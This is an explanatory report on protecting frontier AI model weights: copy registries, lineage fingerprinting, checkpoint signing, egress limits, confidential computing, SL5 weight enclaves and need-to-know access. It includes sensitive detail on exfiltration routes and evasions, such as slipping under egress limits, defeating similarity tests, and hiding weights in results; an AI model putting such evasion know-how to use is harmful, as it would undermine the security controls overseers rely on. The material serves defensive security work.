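Disk usage is a poor guide to which copies matter. For a model with one trillion parameters, the pretraining saves might take up 14 TB each and the fine-tunes 2 TB each, so the two clusters would hold 3,600 TB. The 40 compressed versions add 20 TB, or about half a percent of the total. An engineer trying to save disk space would have little reason to look at them, but their small size makes them the easiest copies to steal.

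The count also leaves out adapters, backups and the running copies that reinforcement learning keeps in memory. Nobody will maintain records on this scale by hand for long. The practical solution is to have the software that saves a checkpoint also write its registry entry, with the hash, parent, owner and location, and to have the storage system reject weight files that have no entry.

### Which rules require a registry

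The EU Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the AI Office, has the clearest requirement. Its appendix on unreleased model parameters begins with the objective of "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". To achieve this, the Code lists a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store parameters. It also calls for access management on those devices, with an alert whenever someone copies parameters to an unmanaged device.

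The phrase "all copies" makes it hard to argue that research copies don't count, as long as the model is within the Code's scope. But the measure itself requires less than the objective does. It requires a list of places, with no mention of hashes, parents, owners or review dates. A spreadsheet of approved storage systems would arguably satisfy the wording, but a lab with only this spreadsheet could not account for its copies, because it wouldn't know what was in each place.

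The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can now enforce them, including by requesting information. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) dates these powers from 2 August 2026. A company that signed the Code should expect to have to show that it has a registry.

Other guidance is less strict. At SL2, RAND accepts that researchers may have untracked copies on the internal network if every copy meets the storage and access requirements. The lab can either block copies that break the rules or search for them regularly. In a separate table of security controls, RAND recommends a central inventory, but only "for production ML models", which in the example above would cover one model and miss 640 copies.

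The SL5 draft has no register of model copies. Its section on configuration management contains a single control, which limits the software that may run near the weights. The register is probably missing because Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as a list of additions to existing government security standards. They note that a lab would also need most of the controls in those standards.

### Searching for copies nobody registered

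A lab that sets up a registry today already has years of old copies, so it has to start by searching for them. It might find, for example, an unregistered half-terabyte folder called "final_v2_test" on a shared research drive.

The search starts with a scan of every storage system for known weight-file formats. Common ones are safetensors, PyTorch's own format and GGUF, which people often use for compressed models. The scanner should identify a file's format from its contents, because anyone can rename a file. It should also flag unusually large files and folders. Folder totals matter because a checkpoint may be split into many shards of a few gigabytes each, none of which looks odd by itself.

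Checking both the size and the format of files finds copies that either check alone would miss. A one-gigabyte adapter is no larger than a film but can be recognised by its format, while an encrypted archive with no recognisable format can only be detected by its size. Neither check detects a small encrypted file, and a scan can't reach a drive in somebody's desk or a machine that belongs to a partner. The lab should include backups and the disks of retired clusters in the scan, and it can get a list of models running in memory from the job scheduler.

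The scanner must never load the files it finds in the usual way, since reading the raw bytes is enough to identify the format and compute a hash. Some formats can run code when loaded, and the scanner has permission to read almost everything in the lab. An attacker could take over that access by leaving a malicious checkpoint in a folder it scans.

Next, the lab compares the hashes with those in the registry. A match means that the file is an exact duplicate, and the lab either adds the location to the existing entry or deletes the extra copy. The half-terabyte folder matches nothing. That proves very little, because every ordinary way of reusing a model changes its hash:

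- fine-tuning changes the weights,
- compression stores them in fewer bits,
- conversion to another format rearranges the same numbers,
- saving for a different number of processors splits them into different files.

A lab can partly fix the last two problems by hashing each of the model's weight tensors separately, in a standard order, instead of hashing the files. A converted copy will then still match if the conversion kept every number the same. No hash can match a compressed or fine-tuned copy to its original.

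The third task is therefore to trace the folder's lineage from other evidence. Configuration files are often stored with the weights and give the number and width of the layers, which narrows the list of possible parents. Job records may show which program wrote the folder and what it loaded first, and read logs can show who opened a likely parent that day. If these records aren't enough, the lab can compare the weights directly, as the next part explains.

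The lab also needs an owner for the folder. The obvious candidates are the person whose account created the files and someone on the project that pays for the space. If that person has left, the head of their old team should take responsibility for the folder or agree to have it deleted.

The lab quarantines anything nobody claims by moving it to restricted storage, blocking all ordinary access and setting a deadline, perhaps 30 days. Deleting it immediately would be simpler, but could destroy the only good copy of something a colleague on leave still needs, or evidence that an intruder was preparing a theft. Until someone establishes its lineage, the lab should protect it as strictly as the most sensitive model it could plausibly have come from.

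### What similarity tests can establish

The weights of two models that share an ancestor resemble each other in detail, even after one model has been trained further. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) use this resemblance to test for shared ancestry from the two sets of weights alone, without training data or running either model.

The test works on the repeated blocks that make up a language model. In each block, one grid of weights (W_in) takes in the signal and another (W_out) passes a correction back. Multiplying them gives a square grid, M = W_out × W_in. Training tends to concentrate part of M along its diagonal in every such model, related or not, so the test subtracts that shared part:

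R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the width of the grid, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder, R, is specific to the model's training history. The test compares R for matching blocks of the two models and averages the results into a score, which is near 1 for related models and near 0 for unrelated ones.

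Thakur and Khoury tested small language models of about 30 million parameters. Compressed descendants scored 0.999 on average, and fine-tuned ones scored 0.980. The lowest-scoring descendant, which had 70% of its weights removed, scored 0.855, while no unrelated model scored above 0.004. The tests went down to 6 bits per weight for the language models and 4 bits for simpler networks. Our half-terabyte folder probably contains 4-bit weights.

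The results on larger public models are encouraging but few. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 scored 0.995 against its base model, while seven independently trained models with the same layout all scored below 0.001. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 much further on program code, scored 0.336, which is still far from zero but suggests that a long enough training run can weaken the signal.

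A thief can't disguise a copy just by shuffling the model's internal units. Shuffling doesn't change what the model does, and it defeats simpler comparisons, but it leaves this score the same. In one experiment on a small network, an attack that pushed the score down to the detection threshold made the network only 1.5% worse at its task, and pushing the score reliably below the threshold made it 12% worse. A thief might well accept a 1.5% loss, so the test is better at sorting out a lab's own disorganized copies than at catching someone who knows about it.

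A high score doesn't show whether the folder came from a registered checkpoint or the checkpoint came from the folder. The test also only works for models of the same depth and width. It treats a distilled model as unrelated to its teacher, so the lab has to record the teacher at the time of training. Setting the test's threshold requires independently trained models of the same layout, and a lab with a secret architecture may have trained it from scratch only once or twice. Even with seven such models, the formal guarantee is only that an unrelated model will pass as a relative at most one time in eight.

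Determining which of two related models is the parent is the harder problem. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers this from the probabilities each model assigns to a set of example answers. Fine-tuning makes the training examples more probable, and later descendants inherit the increase. If model B assigns much higher probabilities than model A to the examples from one task, and similar probabilities to all the others, B is probably A's child. The method analyzes all the models together and picks the family tree that fits best.

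On 25 test trees of seven or nine models, Ogawa and colleagues' method named the right parent 74% of the time when it used the actual training examples, against about 17% for guessing in the seven-model trees. A lab has its own training examples, which helps. But the method assumes that the set contains every model in the tree, that nobody has merged any models and that the list of training tasks is complete. A lab looking for unregistered copies can't assume it has every model, and many labs merge models. Even under good conditions, about one parent in four would be wrong.

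The mistakes may not matter much for protection. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes another fingerprint, which ranked 33 candidate bases for each of five models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It put the true base first once and second four times. Each time it missed, it ranked a close relative from the same developer first. If close relatives inherit the same protection level, naming the wrong one still gives the right protection. The mistake would matter if the lab were tracing a tampered checkpoint, because one relative could be clean and the other not.

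So a similarity test is a good reason to raise a copy's protection level but a poor reason to lower it. If the half-terabyte folder scored 0.98 against a registered SL3 model, that would be enough to protect the folder at SL3. A score near zero would show only that the folder's weights don't descend from the models the lab compared them with.

### Proving that nobody has changed a checkpoint

A hash in the registry shows whether a file has changed since the hash was recorded, but an attacker who can edit both the file and the registry can make them match again. To guard against this, a signer can use a secret key to add a digital signature to the manifest. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, so the attacker would also need the secret key to hide the change.

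CoSAI advises signing a model as early as possible, ideally when the training job creates it, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its release. Companies have mostly started by signing models at release. NVIDIA, for example, has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, which protects customers but doesn't show what happened to the model before publication. The signature also has to be checked just before a program loads the file.

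A single process that hashes two gigabytes a second would need nearly two hours for a 14 TB checkpoint, which is too slow to repeat at every load. If 100 machines hash separate shards in parallel at that rate, hashing the checkpoint takes just over a minute. The manifest makes this possible because it lists each file separately.

When a project fine-tunes a signed checkpoint, the new model's signature can also cover a statement of which parent, data and code went into it. This provides some evidence for the registry's parent field. However, the signer can still be wrong or lying, and CoSAI says a signature does not show that a model performs well or behaves fairly. Keys can also leak, which is why CoSAI's paper describes short-lived signing certificates as an emerging alternative to permanent keys.

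PyTorch saves checkpoints by default in pickle, a format that can carry code. Safetensors files hold only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so a lab can ban pickle files from its registry and convert old ones to safetensors on an isolated machine. CoSAI gives such a ban as an example of a policy to enforce alongside signature checks. The ban stops code in a bad checkpoint from taking over the machine that opens it, but it doesn't protect against altered weights.

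None of this catches sabotage of the training itself. Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed it had fired an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with its model training. *ByteDance sues intern for $1M over AI sabotage* (People Matters) reports that the company sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance said the disruption affected one research project but not its commercial operations. Futurism reported that the company called some online accounts of the damage "seriously exaggerated", and that commenters disputed its version. The allegations come from one side of a lawsuit, and the extent of the damage is unclear.

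Still, the case fits the threat that research copies face. An intern on a research project may be authorized to change training code. If he uses that access to damage a model, the training job will save and sign the damaged weights, and every later signature check will pass. A good lineage record helps afterwards, because investigators can see which version of the code produced each checkpoint, go back to the last one before the interference, and find everything that colleagues built on the later ones. The only measure the EU Code lists specifically against sabotage of training is checking the training data for tampering, which would miss malicious code.

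### Registries as targets

A registry is a map of a lab's most valuable files, and it often runs on software that its makers designed for convenience. When RAND listed weaknesses in machine-learning software in 2024, it cited a January 2024 article in the trade publication CSO about frequent critical flaws in MLflow. The flaws reported in 2026 are still serious:

- Users without permission for an experiment could download its saved model files, and a malicious upload could run code in the browser of anyone who viewed it, according to CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency team.
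- Attackers could overwrite model files belonging to other users. OSV's *Missing Authorization Validation in mlflow/mlflow* (2026) rates this flaw 9.0 out of 10 and gives version 3.10.0 as the fix.
- An attacker with no account could read any file on the server, as Red Hat's *CVE-2026-2614* describes.
- Versions before 3.11.0 created temporary folders with loose permissions, so that someone on the same machine or shared drive could alter a model before it loaded. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* warns that the altered file could then run code.

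It isn't known how many frontier labs rely on MLflow, and some surely have their own tools. Those may be better, but fewer outsiders examine them, so a short list of published flaws would be weak evidence that they are secure.

The list does suggest how to limit the damage. A lab can keep the registry on a different system from the weights, so that breaking into one doesn't give access to the other, and store the signing keys apart from both. It can let researchers see only the entries for their own projects. It should also record changes to entries in a history that nobody can edit, since an attacker who can lower a model's protection level unnoticed may not need to break into anything else. If an intruder deletes an entry to hide a copy, the next regular scan will find weights with no record and quarantine them.

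## Storing weights and limiting how they can leave

Once a lab has found its copies, it needs to keep them where researchers can use them but can't take them elsewhere. Some valuable secrets can be kept offline. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) gives the examples of root certificate authorities, whose keys are used to verify the identity of websites, and the "cold wallets" that keep cryptocurrency off the internet. Weights are different because they are useful only when loaded on a running computer, which in research is usually part of a shared cluster where people run new code every day.

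When a research program requests a checkpoint from storage, the files cross the network and a machine loads them into its accelerators, the GPUs or similar chips that do the calculations. A thief who takes over the program can read everything the program can. The lab can still block the thief from sending the weights out, slow the transfer, or ensure that the program handles only encrypted files.

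### Private storage and key custody

Cloud storage often has an address on the public internet, so anyone with a valid access token can download the files from anywhere. A private link gives the storage an address inside the lab's network. If the lab also closes the public address, a thief can't use a stolen token to download the files from a computer outside that network.

According to its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rejects operations on sensitive resources when the request comes from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. Its cloud policies also block anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. This second control probably prevents more accidents than thefts, since a researcher who picks the wrong destination gets an error message instead of creating an unregistered copy.

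Encryption at rest makes a stolen disk or backup useless without the key. But it doesn't stop a thief who has taken over an account with permission to read the files, because the storage service normally decrypts them automatically for that account. Encryption adds more protection when a separate key service is run by different staff from the storage, since an attacker then has to break into both. If the same people control the storage and the keys, one compromised administrator account can expose everything.

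Encrypting each model with its own key means that one stolen key can open only one model. It also helps with deletion, because destroying the key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including backups that nobody can find. Destroying the key does not affect copies that somebody decrypted earlier and saved elsewhere.

### OpenAI's research clusters in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company combined these pieces in its own clusters as of that June. The account is now dated, but few frontier labs have published as much. The clusters ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and used Kubernetes, a program that assigns jobs to machines and runs each one in a container, which restricts what the job can see and do.

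Researchers connected through a virtual private network and signed in through Azure's identity service, which checked for anomalous logins. Access to storage holding sensitive weights required approval from several people through an internal tool called AccessManager. Before a job started, Kubernetes checked it against baseline rules on container privileges and network access. Some higher-risk jobs ran under gVisor, software that adds a barrier between a container and the host machine. Jobs could then read the weights over a private link. A key management service stored passwords and other credentials and released them only to authorised users and jobs.

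The network blocked a training job from contacting any internet destination that was not on a short list OpenAI had approved. An ordinary office network, by contrast, lets staff open almost any website that nobody has blocked. Under OpenAI's rule, a malicious software package inside a training job could not simply upload the weights to its author's server.

An allowlist of network destinations can still let weights out through a destination it permits. If jobs may upload files to a code-sharing site or an entire cloud storage service, a thief can open an account there and copy the weights to it. OpenAI used private links to storage partly to keep its allowlist short, since jobs using those links don't need to reach storage over the internet.

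Anyone who can edit the list can also get around it. OpenAI defined its infrastructure in code, required several people to approve changes before they were merged, and had software enforce the expected configuration with every change, usually several times a day. If the network rules were part of that code, an unreviewed edit probably wouldn't have lasted long.

Outsiders can't tell how consistently OpenAI applied these protections. It introduced its list of protections for weights with the words "may include" and said that research sometimes needed exceptions, with other controls to compensate. It withheld the details of its detection systems. It said that a security consultancy had tested the environment, but it didn't publish the results. The account describes key management for credentials but not for the weights, and doesn't mention limits on transfer speed.

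OpenAI has since disclosed a little more. Its governance framework lists encryption among the measures for unreleased weights. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes to the company's research clusters after a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused frontier model runs in those clusters that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume.

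The redesigned network is meant to stop an attacker who breaks into only one workload, or one supporting service, from reaching the internet or another internal network. OpenAI also removed shared services that might have been vulnerable and cut back standing privileges. These changes suggest that a single weak service in the older design might have offered a way around the allowlist.

The work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August many workloads for the company's Astra models were still paused. Its main purpose was to contain the models themselves, but the same barriers also make theft by people harder. The August post doesn't specify a limit on outgoing data or who holds the keys to the weights. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* again named sandboxed environments, which isolate a program from other systems, as the safeguard for the research stage.

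### Slowing the exit

A lab can also use an egress limit that restricts how fast data leaves the systems that hold weights. This suits large models because they take far longer to send than most secrets, and a thief can do little with half of one. The same limit would be pointless for most other secrets, because a password or a description of a new training method fits in a single message.

Anthropic introduced limits on the rate of outbound data in May 2025 and called them preliminary and experimental, whereas many of its other new controls followed established practice. When the permitted rate is low, a large transfer stands out and security systems can block it. Anthropic expected to lower the rates over time, until even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very hard to remove the weights unnoticed. For the project, the company also had to work out what data was leaving its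 systems and why, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

As of February 2026, Anthropic still claimed only that egress limits make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which reviews the company's latest risk report, notes that egress limits are still among the ten controls listed for weights. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so the limits may have gaps that outsiders can't see.

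Anthropic has not given a rate in any of these documents. This example assumes a limit of 10 megabits a second, about the speed of a slow home broadband line. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, which would take 1.6 million seconds, or 18.5 days, to transfer at that rate. The table compares this with an ordinary fast connection.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 10 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
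|---|---|---|---|
| Full training checkpoint, one trillion parameters | 14 TB | 130 days | 31 hours |
| The same model's weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 18.5 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same weights at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 4.6 days | 67 minutes |
| Distilled model, three billion parameters at 4 bits | 1.5 GB | 20 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Adapter | 1 GB | 13 minutes | 8 seconds |

The 4-bit row is again the one to plan for. Researchers have studied ways to shrink stolen weights further, so the theft may take less than 4.6 days.

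The figures also hold only if the limit applies to all outgoing traffic combined. If a cluster has four exits and each allows 10 megabits a second, a thief who uses all four can take the 4-bit weights in 28 hours. A limit on each connection is weaker still, because a thief can open many connections. Network limits also can't stop someone from walking out with a disk, which is why OpenAI's 2024 proposals for data centres include a ban on carrying storage devices in or out.

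A thief would have to share the line with legitimate traffic, so the theft would take longer than the figures indicate. If normal work uses 8 of the 10 megabits, copying out the 4-bit weights would take 23 days. A patient thief might prefer the slower transfer, since traffic that stays within its usual range is less likely to set off an alarm.

A delay of a few days helps only if someone notices the transfer before it finishes. Between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday, a 10-megabit line can carry 279 GB, more than half of the 4-bit copy. A lab that investigates alarms only during office hours would want a lower limit or a system that cuts the connection automatically.

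### Small files need a different control

An adapter can leave within minutes under a limit on outbound data. To make a one-gigabyte file take 18.5 days, the lab would have to cut the limit to 5 kilobits a second, about a tenth of the speed of a dial-up modem. Hardly any research could continue at that rate.

For adapters and small distilled models, the lab therefore has to control what leaves and where it goes. If a research job normally sends out test scores and short text answers, the boundary can accept only those formats, with a maximum size for each. A project that needs to release a weight file can submit it through a separate route, where someone approves that particular file and the system checks its hash against the registry.

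A daily limit on each project's outbound data also helps. At 50 MB a day, copying out a one-gigabyte adapter would take 20 days, even on a connection fast enough to serve everyone else. All of a project's accounts have to share one limit, or a thief with several accounts could combine their limits.

These checks are harder to get right than a limit on transfer speed, because a thief can disguise weights as permitted data, for example by hiding them in what looks like a table of results. Storing a sensitive adapter separately from its base model is a useful second defence, but a distilled model needs no base, so anyone who gets the file can run it immediately.

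### Decrypting weights only inside the accelerator

Cryptographic keys are smaller still. A common type is 32 bytes long, short enough to copy onto a sticky note. A thief who already has an encrypted checkpoint needs only its key to get the model. Ordinary cluster software also has to decrypt the weights in the main memory of the host (the computer that controls the accelerators), where anyone with full control of the host can read them.

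Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to remove both weaknesses. OpenAI proposed in May 2024 that weights should stay encrypted until they reach a GPU, and that labs should be able to encrypt them for specific GPUs or groups of GPUs. Thiergart and colleagues make similar features a requirement in the SL5 draft. Put together, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The accelerator starts up and checks that its built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature.
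2. It sends the key service a signed statement of its identity and of the software it is running. This proof is called attestation.
3. If the statement is acceptable, the key service releases the key in a form that only this chip can open.
4. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant part of its memory, and only then decrypts the weights.
5. It encrypts its results before the host can touch them again.

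The host passes encrypted data back and forth but never holds the key, so a thief who steals the file or takes over the host still can't read the weights. This protection doesn't depend on size, so it works as well for an adapter as for the largest model.

Large models also run on many accelerators at once, so the chips have to encrypt the traffic between them. The weights must be unencrypted inside each chip during the calculation, which makes the chip a target for someone with physical access and good laboratory equipment. The SL5 draft therefore calls for chips that detect tampering and might respond by erasing their contents.

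Thiergart and colleagues find that commercial accelerators don't yet meet these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the host's main processor, so the accelerator isn't independent of the host. Manufacturers also don't promise protection against physical attacks.

Even if an accelerator accepts only signed operations that are each harmless alone, a compromised host could run them in an order that copies the weights into the output. The chip might prevent this by checking the sequence as well as the individual operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Another possible fix is to combine many small operations into a few larger ones and verify that none of them can leak data, alone or together. The draft leaves open whether either approach is practical for training, fine-tuning and interpretability.

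OpenAI called confidential computing for GPUs "nascent" in 2024 and warned that vulnerabilities had been found in the versions for ordinary processors. Outside experts still think it is worth pursuing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked possible AI security projects. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Neither was among the six projects that participants rated most cost-effective. Hardware features take years to develop, so a lab that wants them in 2029 needs to talk to chip makers now.

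### Weight enclaves

The SL5 draft combines all these controls in its weight enclaves, which house all work that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights. A larger network around them is for the rest of the lab's sensitive work, and it also has no internet connection. People and programs there can send the model questions and receive answers, but they can't open its files.

Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. Only signed code that the lab has tested can run inside an enclave. The draft also bans interactive coding there, so researchers can't use notebooks, where many of them write a few lines, look at the result and write a few more.

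Hardware restricts how fast data can leave. Anthropic's current limits rely on somebody noticing a theft in progress, while the draft's limit should be low enough to prevent one even if nobody notices. At a limit of about 127 kilobits a second, the half-terabyte copy would take a full year to leave the enclave. That rate still lets out about 4,000 tokens a second, at roughly four bytes of plain text per token. One person reading answers would never notice the limit, but a lab running thousands of AI agents would hit it constantly.

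The draft suggests several ways to stay under the limit. The lab can remove a model's long private reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or send a summary instead of raw results. It can also have the most capable model write an experiment plan and let weaker models in the larger network carry it out.

All of this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that researchers need. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and require other controls where it fails, but don't specify them. It fails for the adapter, which could leave in about 17.5 hours even at 127 kilobits a second.

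Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a case of disks. This creates a portable copy of what the enclave protects, so the decryption key should travel separately and the registry should record the disks like any other storage location.

### What enclaves cost research

The limit on outgoing data hampers interpretability research most, because researchers often record activations, the numbers a model computes internally, and these take up much more space than text. In the K2 Team's 379-billion-parameter flagship, one layer's activations for a single token consist of 6,144 numbers. At 16 bits per number, they take up 12,288 bytes, about 3,000 times as much as the token's text. Recording one layer over a million tokens produces 12.3 GB, which would take 2.7 hours to send out at 10 megabits a second and nine days at 127 kilobits a second.

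Interpretability researchers could do their analysis inside the enclave and export only a chart or a table, but this is slow without a notebook. They often don't know which chart to make before looking at the data, so every new idea requires another round of testing and signing. If a round takes two hours, a question that needs ten attempts involves 20 hours of waiting, when it might once have taken an afternoon.

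**Fine-tuning** is easier to adapt because much of it reuses standard programs with different settings and data. A team can write and debug its code on a less sensitive model in the larger network, then submit the signed version to the enclave. Some errors will still appear only at full scale, and each correction has to go through the process again. New training data from outside also has to wait in an isolated staging area while software screens it and a person reviews anything flagged. That delay may be tolerable for a run planned weeks ahead, but it would frustrate a researcher who wants to try a dataset published that morning.

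Distributed training across several sites may not be possible. The machines in a training run repeatedly exchange gradients, which they use to adjust the weights. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one uncompressed exchange is 2 TB, as large as the model. A courier could carry that volume, and one trip a day would match a steady 185-megabit-per-second connection. But the trip would take too long, because ordinary training requires an exchange at every step, often within seconds.

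Reinforcement learning tolerates delay better, since copies of the model can keep attempting tasks with slightly outdated weights. Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative design in which sites exchange gradients daily on physical media, but it may not train a model as well as the usual method. A lab that can fit its whole run in one facility avoids the problem, but it must build a very large data centre to the draft's physical standard.

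Even researchers who never enter an enclave would have to change how they work, because every place with access to the larger network must be a hardened room without wireless devices, cameras or microphones. They could not work on these systems from home or join a video call from the same desk.

Some questions the draft leaves open directly affect these costs. It doesn't set a bandwidth limit or specify whether an enclave needs its own building or only its own room or rack. The most important open question for training is whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a top-tier state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If so, the rule on physical media could be relaxed. The draft also leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

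A network with no outside connection is usually called "air-gapped". OpenAI objected in 2024 that the term is underspecified, because somebody has to manage the computers, which requires access. For only the most sensitive workloads, it preferred flexible isolation that lets AI systems work without any connection to untrusted networks, with equally careful limits on the management network.

In May 2026 updates to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It still built prototype environments and ran real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. In October it reported that it had largely met this goal and planned to put systems that run models into isolated environments soon. The prototypes did not include matching physical security, and Anthropic gave no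 figure for the lost productivity.

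## Deciding who may use which model

Limits on storage and outgoing data apply to everyone inside a lab's network, but the lab also has to decide who may use which model. Need-to-know access gives a model only to the people whose current work requires it, so a stolen account or a dishonest employee can reach fewer copies. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't aim to stop staff who have access to weights or can request it. Need-to-know access partly makes up for this gap by reducing the number of such staff, since a lab can't guarantee that all of them are trustworthy.

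### Project groups

The usual method is to attach permissions to projects rather than individuals. A project lead names the members and lists the models they need, and the storage system gives the group access to only those models. Members get the group's access when they join and lose it when they leave.

The lab in the registry example had 340 distinct sets of weights and 40 fine-tuning projects. If each project has five researchers and all 200 researchers can open every model, there are 68,000 pairs of a researcher and a model they could steal. If each researcher can open only seven models (their project's five checkpoints, its compressed version and the parent model), there are 1,400 pairs, or about 2% as many.

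That figure overstates how much protection project groups provide. The groups keep projects apart, but if all 40 projects start from the same parent, 200 people can still read the lab's most valuable base model.

### Using a model without holding its files

To protect the shared parent, the lab has to separate permission to query a model from permission to read its files. Someone with query access sends prompts through an internal service and gets answers. The lab can record those queries, limit their number and cut them off at any time, but it can't take back a file that somebody has copied. Many researchers only need query access. Fine-tuning and interpretability work require a program to read the weights, but the person who starts the program doesn't necessarily need to read them.

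| Permission | What it allows | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Sending prompts and reading answers | Dangerous answers; training an imitation on the outputs |
| Run approved jobs | Fine-tuning or measuring a model with code the lab has checked | Results that contain hidden weights |
| Read files | Opening or copying the weights with any program | Theft of the whole model |
| Change files | Editing or replacing the weights | Tampering that spreads to later models |

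In the example, all 200 researchers could start fine-tuning jobs from the parent model, but only the few engineers who run the service could read the parent's files. This restriction works only if the lab controls the code that the jobs run. If researchers can submit any program, a program can copy the weights into its results, so permission to run jobs amounts to permission to read the files. The fine-tuned model needs the same protection because it contains nearly everything a thief would want from the parent.

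Query access is risky even without access to the weights, especially for a helpful-only model, because someone can ask it for instructions for growing a pathogen. A lab might reasonably let all its staff query the production model but only a handful query the helpful-only version.

### Ending access

People rarely ask to have access they no longer need removed. If nobody else removes it, a researcher who works on four of these projects in two years can end up with access to as many as 28 models. Setting an expiry date on each grant limits the problem. If grants last 90 days and people leave projects at random times, a forgotten grant stays active for an average of 45 days after they leave.

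The lab can link permissions to staff records so that a transfer ends the old access the same day. Permissions still need expiry dates, because some people move to new work without formally changing teams. When the lab removes someone's access, it should also close their open sessions, stop their running jobs and replace any passwords the group shared. It should use the registry to deal with any copies they have already made.

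Renewals can easily become a formality. Reviewing each of the 1,400 combinations every 90 days would take about 5,600 decisions a year, and approvers would soon agree to everything. Reviewing each project's members and models together takes about 160 decisions a year.

OpenAI built AccessManager to handle decisions about model access in its research clusters. As of June 2024, each resource had a policy that determined who could approve access to it, and the tool routed requests to those people. The policies could be strict or flexible, and access to sensitive resources expired after a set time unless the holder renewed it.

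The tool also addressed a common reason for excessive access: people don't know which role to request. An employee who needs one folder may request a broad role because it is sure to include that folder. When someone searched AccessManager for a resource, GPT-4 suggested more specific roles that would give access to it. People still checked the suggestion when making the request, and again during approval if the policy required approval. OpenAI didn't disclose how long grants lasted or how many people could read weights at any one time, so outsiders can't tell how narrow access was in practice.

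### OpenAI's information tents

OpenAI has also restricted who may know about some projects, the Financial Times reported in July 2025, citing several unnamed people close to the company. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reproduces the opening of that report, which describes stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. The effort began in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

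OpenAI has limited discussion of some projects to staff with clearance, a practice known as "information tenting". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*, staff could discuss the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, with its developers only if they were cleared for the project. The restrictions caused friction between teams. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports one person's complaint that staff had "everything or nothing", though the company later began giving people access to only the parts of a project they needed.

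OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to a particular incident. It accused DeepSeek of training a model on ChatGPT's output, but the tents would not have prevented this, because customers can collect a model's answers without knowing anything about the project that produced the model.

### Why ideas are harder to separate than files

Tenting restricts conversations as well as files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examine that harder problem in their July 2026 RAND study of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. They drew on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts, and identified 44 ways to steal such insights. RAND's earlier work on weights had already covered 38 of these. Most of the six new ones involve watching or listening to people:

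- former employees who take knowledge with them,
- conversations designed to draw out secrets,
- surveillance from outside the building,
- surveillance from inside it,
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder,
- poisoning training data so that a model leaks insights.

A lab can keep a weight file on one guarded system and let people use the model from elsewhere, but people have to know an idea to apply it. A training recipe may exist in code, in a document and in its developers' memories, and the lab can't delete those memories when a developer resigns. Ideas also lack the protection that a large file size gives weights. Workshop participants thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism behind modern language models could leak through an overheard phone call.

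Brass-Gershovich and colleagues organise their five insight security levels around compartmentalization, which means dividing sensitive knowledge into separate areas so that one spy or stolen account exposes only part of it. Each level corresponds to the same class of attacker as the matching RAND level for model weights.

| Insight level | How the lab separates knowledge | Examples of other demands on staff |
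|---|---|---|
| 1 | No dedicated separation | Ordinary security practices |
| 2 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | Security training and formal exit procedures |
| 3 | Named compartments with member lists, enforced by software | No personal devices for research; a confidentiality agreement for each compartment |
| 4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Travel approval; reporting of relationships; searches on leaving secure areas |
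| 5 | Staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one | No remote work on insights; possibly living on site |

The study illustrates the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. She needs to know how another team's secret recipe for cheaper training depends on the data. With no separation, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1, she opens the recipe in a repository available to every employee. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data. At level 3, a member of the other team prepares a version without the techniques and sends it through a monitored channel. The transfer raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything.

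Chen gets an answer to her question in every case, but she loses the chance to read the recipe and notice something she hadn't thought to ask about. The summary is also limited by how well its author understands her work.

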